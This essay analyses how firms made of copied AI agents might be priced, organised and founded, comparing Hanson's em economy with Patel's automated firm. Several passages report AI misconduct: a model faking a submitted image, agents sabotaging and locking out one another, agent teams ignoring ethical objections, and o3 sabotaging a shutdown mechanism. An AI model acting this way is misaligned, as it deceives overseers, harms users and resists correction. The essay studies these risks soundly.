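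Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (March 2025) reported that the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the best model's horizon would have reached six hours by November 2026. Instead, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

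The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the November figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

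In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the easier progress below that length cannot explain the growth in time horizons since then.

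METR's tasks still leave out much of what an employee does. METR recently added some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

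OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the best figures for ordinary office work at an AI company. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks its agents completed with nobody stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

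A success rate of 46% would be poor for an employee, though it is impressive for an assistant. If a project consists of five such tasks and all of them have to succeed, the agent finishes it about 2% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody repairs them. In practice agents notice some of their mistakes, but a human still has to find the others. OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the research priorities and judge the results.

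On OpenAI's tasks, agents probably succeed half the time when the task is about two or three hours long, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an even wider gap in the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's work were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and those for the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long. Naam's estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

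Some of this gap comes from choosing 80% as the success threshold. Success at OpenAI falls slowly with length, from 46% to 35% when tasks become twice as long, so only very short tasks reach 80%. The kind of work matters more than the length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An employer can therefore learn more from how agents do on its own kind of work than from a single time horizon.

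The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of jobs. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

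When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In *AI打工大排行* (July 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. Longer projects were not consistently harder for the agents, which is another reason not to judge them by task length alone.

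Part of the gain came from having one agent do the work while another inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, until the second agent was satisfied or the money ran out. AI reviewers were much less successful as final judges, overstating GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image that reviewers could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. An automated firm would need managers who can catch such fakes.

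Agents score higher on two tests that cover a narrower range of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, the contract lawyer's field.

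A report with good charts and one serious error may meet most of Epoch's criteria and still be unusable, so a score of 65% does not mean an employer could replace 65% of the staff. Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Nobody has yet built Aschenbrenner's remote worker, though his date of 2027 has not passed. The Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixfold in under nine months, and another increase of that size would take it close to 100%. Progress could easily slow before the score gets that high, because the remaining projects may need the professional software and visual judgment that agents lack.

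### What does a copy cost?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel writes that once a company has one engineer as good as Google's Jeff Dean, "the marginal copy costs pennies". Starting another instance does cost almost nothing if the hardware is available, but running it can be expensive. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Patel also distinguishes the two costs. He writes that the cost of filling a role will be the computing power it consumes, and he imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive.

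The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, because several usually worked at once. Dividing the $2,400 bill by 5.7 gives about $420 for an agent's workday, or $53 an hour. This estimate is rough because the $2,400 is a median and the 5.7 is an average. OpenAI's own costs are also probably below its list prices, but the hourly figure is still far more than pennies.

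The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index were cheaper. Their 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, which works out at $21 an hour. An agent may get much more done in an hour than a freelancer, so the hourly rates alone don't settle which is the better buy. The cost of an acceptable project is a fairer comparison. The testers capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5, whose developer charged more for each unit of text, and at $50 for the other two models. If every attempt had used its whole budget, the results would be as follows:

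| Model | Budget per attempt | Acceptable projects | Cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 16.1% | $932 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $602 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $794 |

These figures are upper limits, because many attempts may have cost less than the cap. But they leave out the cost of having a person sort the good work from the bad. An employer who knows in advance which projects suit an agent would pay much less. For a project chosen at random, the agents of July 2026 had no clear price advantage over a human, even though anyone could copy them.

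Cheap copying also encourages people to run more copies. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that a typical researcher used about $600 of tokens a day. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day. Emberson measured the recent growth in the value of this use in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher to almost $10 million a day, so growth has to slow soon.

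Those researchers seem to think the agents are worth the money. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is a strong preference, but the question was hypothetical, and AI researchers are better placed than most workers to use such tools.

A shortage of memory chips may keep the cost of running AI agents high for a while. Each running instance needs fast memory to hold the model and the text it is working on, and demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce and raised the price of phones and computers. Hanson's forecast of rapid growth assumes that factories can produce digital workers as fast as they produce other machines. Memory factories can't currently keep up that pace, and while the shortage lasts, their owners collect part of what employers would otherwise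 save on labour.

Another reason a model has no single running cost is that it often does better work if its user pays for more computing, as the inspecting agent in the Remote Labor Index did. An employer might therefore spend $5 running a model on a routine lease and $5,000 running the same model on a merger agreement. Hanson's em, by contrast, costs more to run faster, but its ability stays the same.

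### When the worker is a trained model

Hanson's account of wages starts with the lowest fee at which someone will still agree to be copied, because an em can refuse. A trained model has no such minimum, so his conclusion that competition pushes the price of labour towards running costs requires fewer assumptions for AI than for ems. It doesn't depend on finding a few hundred talented people willing to live on very little, and Hanson's argument with Caplan about docile ems no longer affects the price.

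Hanson's prediction that wages will make up a larger share of world income does not apply to AI agents. He counts what emulations earn as wages, even when they spend it all on hardware. When an employer rents an AI agent, the money goes to the company that developed it and the owners of the computers. AI agents would therefore probably lower labour's share of income, even if they did the same amount of work as emulations.

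AI agents work much like simpler spurs. They do not rest, and developers already start an instance for one task and stop it afterwards. As with a spur, the employer loses whatever the instance learned unless something records it.

The price depends on how much developers compete. In Hanson's formula, a clan charges for hardware, a share of its training costs and a bonus for being better than the next clan. A developer can set prices the same way. If a model costs $1 billion to train and customers keep an average of one million instances running for a year, each instance has to earn $1,000 above its running cost to cover the training. With 100,000 instances, each has to earn $10,000. Large developers therefore have the advantage that Hanson expects large clans to have, and it extends across many occupations because one model can draft contracts and write code.

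But Hanson expected the bonus to be small, because the best of billions of people is barely better than the second best. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and their models can differ much more. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as the next model, and Anthropic charged more for it. So digital labour is more likely to sell for little more than its running cost when it comes from models that several rivals can match than when it comes from the best model.

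Rival firms can also rent the same model. Two law firms on opposite sides of a merger may use identical agents, so neither can gain an advantage by hiring the better one. This matches Hanson's prediction that the best workers will be available to many employers at once. His account of loyalty between workers and firms does not hold, because a developer that sells to every firm in an industry has less reason to favour one of them. Hanson expects clans to form closer ties with the firms that employ them and to buy shares in those firms so that each side can trust the other.

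Developers can also make much larger changes to a model than the small tweaks Hanson allows for ems. Even without fully understanding a model, they can train it further on new material or distil it, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. Patel expects companies to distil specialists for individual jobs, such as a data-centre operator with deep knowledge of every component.

He thinks these specialists would still share most factual knowledge, because facts take up little room. A model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If human-level AI needs more than a trillion parameters, a plumbing model could keep the physics using only a small share of them. He expects models to specialise in skills and judgment, which probably take more room.

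This removes the basis for most of Hanson's sociology, which he infers from the habits of the most productive humans. For instance, he expects the typical em to have a subjective age of 50 or more because people reach peak productivity late. A developer that wants a more careful agent can train for carefulness instead of looking for a careful person to scan. Hanson's reasoning about training still applies, since a developer can try several versions and copy only the best.

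Hanson's concern about theft also applies to AI agents, though the victim would be the developer rather than the copied mind. He expects most ems to fear that someone will steal a copy of their mind and torture or enslave it, expose its secrets or exploit the investment in its skills. Only the last two risks apply to a model's developer. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. The thief would get a skilled workforce without paying to train it, but would still need the hardware to run it.

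Finally, new models replace old ones within months. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, three months after Fable 5 led the Remote Labor Index, and soon moved on to Fable 5.2. Hanson's ems also become outdated as their minds grow less flexible, but he expects that to take up to a few subjective centuries. If the model in the earlier example lasts six months instead of a year, each of its million instances must contribute at a rate of $2,000 a year to recover the $1 billion. A shorter life makes having many customers even more valuable.

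Frequent replacement of models also weakens Hanson's 1994 argument that the first few dozen uploads might keep most jobs because they would have the most experience. A developer may keep its lead through its data, staff and customers, but no particular model stays in use for long. The notes and files an agent leaves behind may matter more to an employer than the agent, because the employer can give them to the next model and a rival that rents the same model doesn't have them.

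## How would firms of copies be run, and would one firm absorb the rest?

An employer who can copy a good worker can also copy a group of workers who are used to working together. Hanson expects em firms to do this routinely. Suppose a lawyer, an accountant and three clerks handle house sales, each costs $10,000 a year to run, and they need three months to learn to work together. Those months cost $12,500. A firm that assembles a new team in each of 1,000 offices pays that 1,000 times, or $12.5 million. If it copies the first team instead, it pays the $12,500 once, which comes to $12.50 per office.

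House sales would be what Hanson calls mass labour, where there is work for many copies of the same team. A team's members start together, end or retire together, almost never split up and mostly socialise with each other. In niche labour, colleagues coordinate less about when they start and retire. An expert on shipwreck claims, for instance, might move between several teams that each need her for a week.

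Hanson expects teammates to be alike in age and other social traits but to have different information and ways of thinking. He also thinks relationships are simpler if each social setting includes only one em from any clan. So a typical team would be five different people whom the firm copies as a set, rather than five copies of one person.

Em managers would run fast, which would let each of them supervise more staff. If each subordinate needs an hour of the manager's thought a day, a manager who works eight hours at the same speed as the staff can supervise eight people, and a firm with 4,096 workers needs four layers of management. At eight times the speed, each manager can supervise 64 people, and two layers are enough. The gain would be smaller for work that needs live conversation, because a fast manager still has to wait for slower staff to speak.

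Hanson predicts that em firms would be larger and better managed than ours, with more narrowly defined jobs. They would also have higher market shares but lower markups (the gap between price and cost). This combination is unusual, since a firm with a large market share can often charge more, but it makes sense if, as he expects, ems care more about cost than novelty and buy a smaller variety of products. The cheapest producer of a standard product can win most of the market, but it loses those customers if it raises its price.

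### Clans inside the firm

Ems would trust their clans more than people today trust their families, so Hanson expects clans to borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate over jobs as single units. A firm that employed thousands of copies from one clan would therefore face something like a very tight-knit union. If one copy discovered how to get a bonus without doing useful work, she could tell all the others.

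Hanson thinks clans would discourage this by staking their reputations on their members, and the shares he expects them to buy in their employers would also help. Suppose a trick earns the clan $100 in bonuses and costs the firm $300. A clan that owns a tenth of the firm loses $30 as a shareholder and still gains $70 overall. The clan loses money on the trick only if it owns more than a third of the firm. Reputation is probably the stronger deterrent, because a clan with 100,000 lawyers in other firms could lose far more than $100 if those firms found out. Hanson thinks firms with this kind of trust could adopt unusual ways of working, and that their staff would concentrate on being useful instead of looking good in evaluations.

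Trust within a clan can also harm the firm. If the finance director and the auditor are copies of the same person, the auditor may go easy on her. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and that firms would need strong rules against it. He also expects ems to rely less on professional experts, whose advice might favour their own clan. He compares copy clans with the family clans of farming societies, which cooperated well internally but discouraged people from moving, changing jobs or dealing fairly with outsiders. Industrial economies gained flexibility by weakening those ties, and he expects em firms to avoid depending too heavily on any one clan.

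A firm with several powerful clans can have a different problem, unstable coalitions. If five clans with equal votes have $99 to divide, three of them can outvote the other two and take $33 each. The two losers can then offer one of the winners $39 to switch sides and keep $30 each for themselves. The newly excluded pair can respond with an offer of their own, and so on, because any division can be overturned by a better offer. Hanson warns that such shifting coalitions might dominate the politics of em firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and constant changes of policy.

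### One executive in every office

Patel's automated firm depends on a single mind to a degree that Hanson expects em firms to avoid. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies would set every product's strategy, review every code change, answer customers and handle negotiations. A human chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees directly, but the AI one could oversee as many as its computers allowed. The whole company would follow "a single coherent vision".

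The copies would also report back to Patel's central model, which he calls mega-Sundar. A human executive knows the company through filtered reports and a few meetings, but mega-Sundar would learn from everything its copies saw. Patel suggests that the copies could write summaries or pass on the patterns of numbers with which a model represents ideas internally, or that engineers could edit the central model's parameters to add a particular insight. Mega-Sundar would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they had learned, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

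Summaries alone would not achieve this. If each of 30,000 copies wrote 500 words a day, the central model would receive 15 million words daily. It could split the reading among many instances, but those instances would then have to exchange summaries of what mattered, so the information would again be filtered. Passing on internal patterns or editing parameters might avoid the problem, but both would have to work far more reliably than anything firms do with their agents today. Patel mentions in a footnote that firms may not want such rich communication, because writing a short message forces the sender to work out what is important.

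Shared documents help when they are short enough for everyone to read. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a simulation of a company of AI agents became too easy once every role could see the same memo, and the company "behaved like a group editing one note". But agents who each hold a different piece of the evidence often fail to combine it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while those favouring the better one were scattered among them.

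A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, Anthropic's best performer, did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Groups went wrong because agents either kept quiet about what only they knew or gave way once the group seemed to agree, as people do in the same test. The agents could understand each other, since those in each group ran on the same model and could talk freely. The large lead of Mythos 5 suggests that better models may largely overcome this problem.

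### Do the copies want what the firm wants?

A principal-agent problem arises when the person doing a job wants something different from what the person paying for it wants. A salesman may offer needless discounts to reach his bonus, or a manager may hire more staff than she needs because a large department looks impressive. Patel claims that an automated firm doesn't have this problem with its employees. The argument is that a model needs no salary and has no career to protect. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can at least try to train AI agents not to shirk.

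But Hadfield and Koh also stress that developers cannot be sure what their agents are trying to achieve. Training rewards a model for certain behaviour, and no set of rewards covers every situation, just as no employment contract does. Developers also cannot read a model's goals from its billions of parameters. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. It also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, though nobody had trained it to do that. If the executive model has a flaw like that, all 30,000 managers have it too.

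Copies can also come into conflict because they have different orders, even when nothing is wrong with the model's goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running on the same model each had instructions to rewrite a program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to shut down each other's programs, lock each other out and disguise their own work. Most runs with two of the older models ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

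An automated firm would create a milder version of this conflict whenever it told one copy to raise sales and another to reduce legal risk. Human firms do the same, but their employees know that the other department exists and can ask a common boss to decide, so the experiment is harsher than conditions in an ordinary firm. It still shows that agents running on the same model don't necessarily share the same aims, since most of their aims come from their instructions.

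Teams may also pursue the firm's goal too narrowly. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team and gave them 12 tasks in which profit or another business goal conflicted with ethics. On every task, the team did better than a single agent on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target the most profitable customers, which it thought would exploit them. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas and repeatedly refinancing their loans, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

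This could happen without any agent being greedy, because agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, focused on that job and overlooked the larger task. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later discussions. The extra profit might not benefit shareholders either, since the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million over a similar strategy. The difference between team and single agent was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this problem by training, but an owner cannot assume that a team will behave like its members.

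Patel expects the conflict of interest between executives and shareholders to get worse, because the executive model and its copies would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". Today's owners learn about trouble partly from managers who quarrel, resign or talk to the auditors. If the chief executive and all the managers are the same model, there may be nobody inside who disagrees and wants to tell the owners. Hanson's mix of clans would quarrel more, but it would give the owners more than one source of information.

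### When does adding copies help?

The best evidence on whether a team of agents does better than a single agent comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing. Teams performed anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than the single agent.

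Most of the difference came from the kind of task. Teams with a central coordinator did best on financial analysis, where agents can investigate separate questions and combine the answers. All the teams did worse, by 39% to 70%, on a planning game in which each step limits what is possible next. With a fixed computing budget, every message to a teammate leaves less for thinking about the problem. Checking also limited mistakes, which multiplied about 17-fold by the final answer when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed their results, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator.

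Kim and colleagues also found that a team usually stops helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. This would make large teams useful less often, since single agents pass that mark on more tasks every year. Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared one agent with a team of three from the same model, in which one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy.

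The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Yang and Shi then removed the spending limit in the two cases where the 45% rule had predicted that a team would win. There the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text. However, the team's coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the agent that received its orders to change the database failed to carry out about three-quarters of them exactly as written. A better-designed team might have lost by less. The results don't confirm the 45% rule, because the team failed to win even where the single agent was weak.

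Several studies have looked for the best team size. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could communicate, which is 28 pairs for a team of eight and 496 for a team of 32. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. In one comparison on abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The amount of text was the same each time, so longer conversations don't explain the drop. But the comparison used only 17 questions, asked three times each, so the drop amounts to four answers out of 51.

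In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used 1 to 32 agents to build web applications and found that each agent processed the least text when there were about eight. This is limited evidence that eight is the best size, because the total text processed rose with every agent added. A customer who wanted one application for the lowest bill would have used a single agent, if its work was good enough. In NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, among groups of 4 to 128 agents, those with 16 did best on one artificial task. The best sizes of 4, 8 and 16 come from different models, tasks and measures, and don't point to any general limit.

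Far larger groups can work if the job divides easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the places both had searched, the cost per flaw was about the same.

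Groups of 10 to 80 agents did much worse when Anthropic asked them to build a computer game together in 12 hours. All the games were bad, and making one agent the chief executive hardly helped. With two older models, larger groups got a much smaller share of their changes into the finished program, because the changes often clashed and the agents abandoned them. Some newer models avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent model, worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

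The software company Cursor reports that hundreds of agents can work on the same program. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes Cursor's system, in which planners create tasks, workers carry them out and a judge decides whether the project is finished. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor found that agents with too little structure duplicated work and drifted off course, but too much structure made the system fragile.

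These limits apply to how many agents can share one job, and a firm can be much larger than its teams. The company with 1,000 house-sale offices employs 5,000 workers, but no clerk needs to talk to more than four colleagues. If a team of five works well, copying it for another client adds almost no coordination work within each team. How large such a firm can grow depends on whether its teams benefit from having the same owner.

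### Cheaper coordination, inside and outside

The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why firms exist. Finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work all cost money, so it is often cheaper to employ somebody and tell them what to do. Organising people also costs money, and it gets harder as the firm grows. A firm expands until organising one more task inside the firm costs as much as buying it from outside.

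Suppose each task bought outside costs $50 in searching, bargaining and checking, and that organising one more task inside costs one cent for every task the firm already handles. The firm then grows to 5,000 tasks, because at that size both options cost $50. AI could change either cost:

| Cost of buying a task outside | Cost of organising it inside, per task already handled | Size at which the firm stops growing |
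|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 cent | 5,000 tasks |
| $50 | 0.1 cent | 50,000 tasks |
| $5 | 0.1 cent | 5,000 tasks |
| $1 | 0.1 cent | 1,000 tasks |

Patel focuses on coordination inside firms. He thinks exact copies would communicate so efficiently that firms would probably become much larger than they are now. Mahroum (2025), in *Will AI Kill the Firm*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory. He argues that if software solves the coordination problems that once justified corporate hierarchies, the traditional reason for having firms begins to disappear.

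Either result is possible, depending on which cost falls faster. Two companies that rent the same model could communicate as well as copies within one firm, so good communication between copies doesn't determine the result. The companies would still worry about secrets, cheating and who pays when something goes wrong. Common ownership removes some of those worries, so Patel's conclusion seems more likely for work that involves confidential data or is hard to check. For standard work that a buyer can inspect, agents could make outside suppliers so easy to find and compare that firms buy more and do less themselves.

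Hadfield and Koh give two other reasons to expect large firms. An AI firm's work generates data that can improve all its agents at once, so the biggest producer may also improve fastest. And a firm whose agents can apply their skills in many industries has less reason to stay in one. They describe a model in which the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones as it gets cheaper to keep many different skills in one firm. They add that large firms don't necessarily have the power to overcharge, which is compatible with Hanson's combination of high market shares and low markups.

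### Would copies merge into superorganisms?

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could make all its spurs from a copy of a worker saved when she was rested and alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Like Hanson's clans, the group could also train many copies and keep only the best.

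Loyalty would be easier to secure too. The group could put copies through staged temptations, choose a version that passed and use only that one. Experience might change a copy's values, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time. Cursor already restarts its coding agents periodically, though it does this to prevent drift and tunnel vision rather than disloyalty.

Competition would then favour superorganisms. In the earlier example, a trained lawyer earns $10,010 a year and costs $10,000 to run. A group whose lawyers did 20% more work on the same hardware could pay about $12,000 for it, which would price out lawyers who refused to be deleted. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of an unregulated em population. He thinks they might also combine into a single world authority, since inspectors whose values never changed could enforce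 agreements between them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones. The cells of a body cooperate more closely than the members of a species, and a team more closely than a nation. If sharing values were easy, larger groups would presumably do it more. He doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that someone can keep identical in every copy. Copies that adapt to different work may change their values, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of effort. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

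He also thinks relying on one central version would slow innovation. If one copy spends years learning to negotiate leases while another learns to argue in court, there may be no way to combine their skills in one mind. The group would then have to choose a version that is fairly good at both but worse at each than the specialist. Patel's merging is meant to solve this problem, which makes it one of the most important assumptions in his essay.

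Hanson argues that contracts can achieve most of what Shulman wants from devotion. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay its way. The em must be willing to accept such terms, but this requires much less than total loyalty to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by other clans, and it would cost little to apply the same rules among copies of one person.

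This is a convincing reply to the idea that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. On a smaller scale, the two views are closer than they appear. Hanson expects each clan to sell its labour as a single unit, and he concedes that copies trained for the same range of jobs could more easily share values. He expects the efficient scale of training to set the size of such groups. For ems, that might mean one clan in one occupation. An AI model can work in dozens of occupations, so his concession allows for much larger groups of AI agents than of ems.

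Developers already delete instances without asking them, which seems to meet Shulman's main condition. But Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. And the copies that fought over a programming language show that agents can lack a shared aim even if all of them are disposable.

### Profit and loss as an outside check

Even if one firm could coordinate everything, it would need some way to find out whether it was doing the right things. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen starts from an old argument that Soviet planners could in theory have calculated an efficient plan for the whole economy, but would have needed vastly more computing power than they had. Companies now solve planning problems with millions of variables every day, so a shortage of computing power is a weaker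 argument against planning than it used to be.

Branwen thinks the better argument is that a firm can plan efficiently for the wrong goal. A company chooses its own measures of success, such as clicks or delivery times, and can improve them quickly while losing touch with what customers will pay for. Bankruptcy gives much slower feedback. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions and at the end learns only whether it survived, not which decisions were to blame. But a firm that runs out of money fails however well it does on its own measures. He therefore expects the best systems to combine fast planning inside the firm with a slow, unbiased check from outside.

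Patel uses this argument to explain why a single firm need not take over the economy. A company that grows too large risks planning for a market that no longer resembles the real one. He suggests it might imitate the market internally by giving more money and computing power to departments that perform well. That would help with departments that sell to the public. But if the chip department sells only to the phone department, head office sets the price of the chips and therefore decides which of the two looks profitable. A firm that owned every supplier would have no outside price to compare with its own.

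Patel also thinks the balance may move towards larger firms as AI makes feedback faster. And a single giant firm could still form even if, without an outside check, it would eventually run badly. Mistakes can take years to show up as losses, while a firm of copies could expand as quickly as it could obtain hardware. With a big enough lead, it could buy most of its rivals before anyone knew that it had grown too large.

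## Would new firms be founded faster?

Hanson and Patel give no founding rate, and some of their premises suggest faster founding while others suggest slower. Both expect larger firms, so an economy of a given size would have room for fewer of them. But copying a whole team would make a new firm much easier to staff. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel points out that an investor could make 100 copies of an AI Elon Musk, which is impossible with the human one, and send each into a different industry with $100 million in seed money. That would cost $10 billion and might produce 100 new companies. Patel also asks why a company that can copy any worker would pay another firm's markup. If it did the work itself, the same 100 copies would run 100 new divisions of that company instead of new firms.

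In the imagined history of *Looking back from 2041*, the biggest companies are best placed to start new firms because they have the most data on which management practices work. Conglomerates make up a growing share of the economy until regulators break up the monopolies.

Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling would multiply total output about 4,000-fold in a year. The number of firms is total output divided by the output of the average firm, so if the average firm grew as fast as the economy, the number would stay the same and new firms would only replace those that close. Even if the average firm grew 100-fold, there would be about 40 times as many firms at the end of the year as at the start. That would take at least 39 new firms for every existing one, or a founding rate of at least 3,900%.

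The 3,900% figure depends on the economy doubling every month, and it is so high mainly because a year would include 12 doublings. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, put the US founding rate at 8.9% in 2021, when more than 476,000 firms started. Over 15 years, roughly the time Hanson says the industrial economy has taken to double, that rate adds up to about 1.3 new firms for each existing one. In an em economy whose average firm stayed the same size, each doubling would need one new firm for each existing one, plus replacements for any that closed. Relative to growth, then, firms might start no more often than they do now.

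### A thousand firms or a thousand branches

Suppose an economy has 10,000 firms, and one of them is a successful bookkeeping business for dentists in one city, run by ten AI workers. The owner wants to copy the team into 1,000 other cities. The owner could sell a copy to a different investor in each city, set up 1,000 subsidiaries, or open 1,000 branches of the existing company.

| | 1,000 separate owners | 1,000 subsidiaries | 1,000 branches |
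|---|---|---|---|
| New digital workers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New legal companies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| New firms, counted by owner | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Founding rate, counted by owner | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In all three cases, the dentists get the same service and the copying costs the same. The founding rate is 10% or zero depending only on who owns the teams, so we can't tell from cheap copying alone whether the rate would rise.

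The owner may prefer separate firms if local investors have money that the owner lacks. Subsidiaries keep a lawsuit in one city from reaching the assets in the others. If the team's methods are secret, the owner may prefer branches, because any of 1,000 outside owners could leak them. If the workers run on a model that anyone can rent, strangers can start similar businesses without buying the team. This last route seems the most likely to raise the founding rate, because it doesn't need the successful firm's consent.

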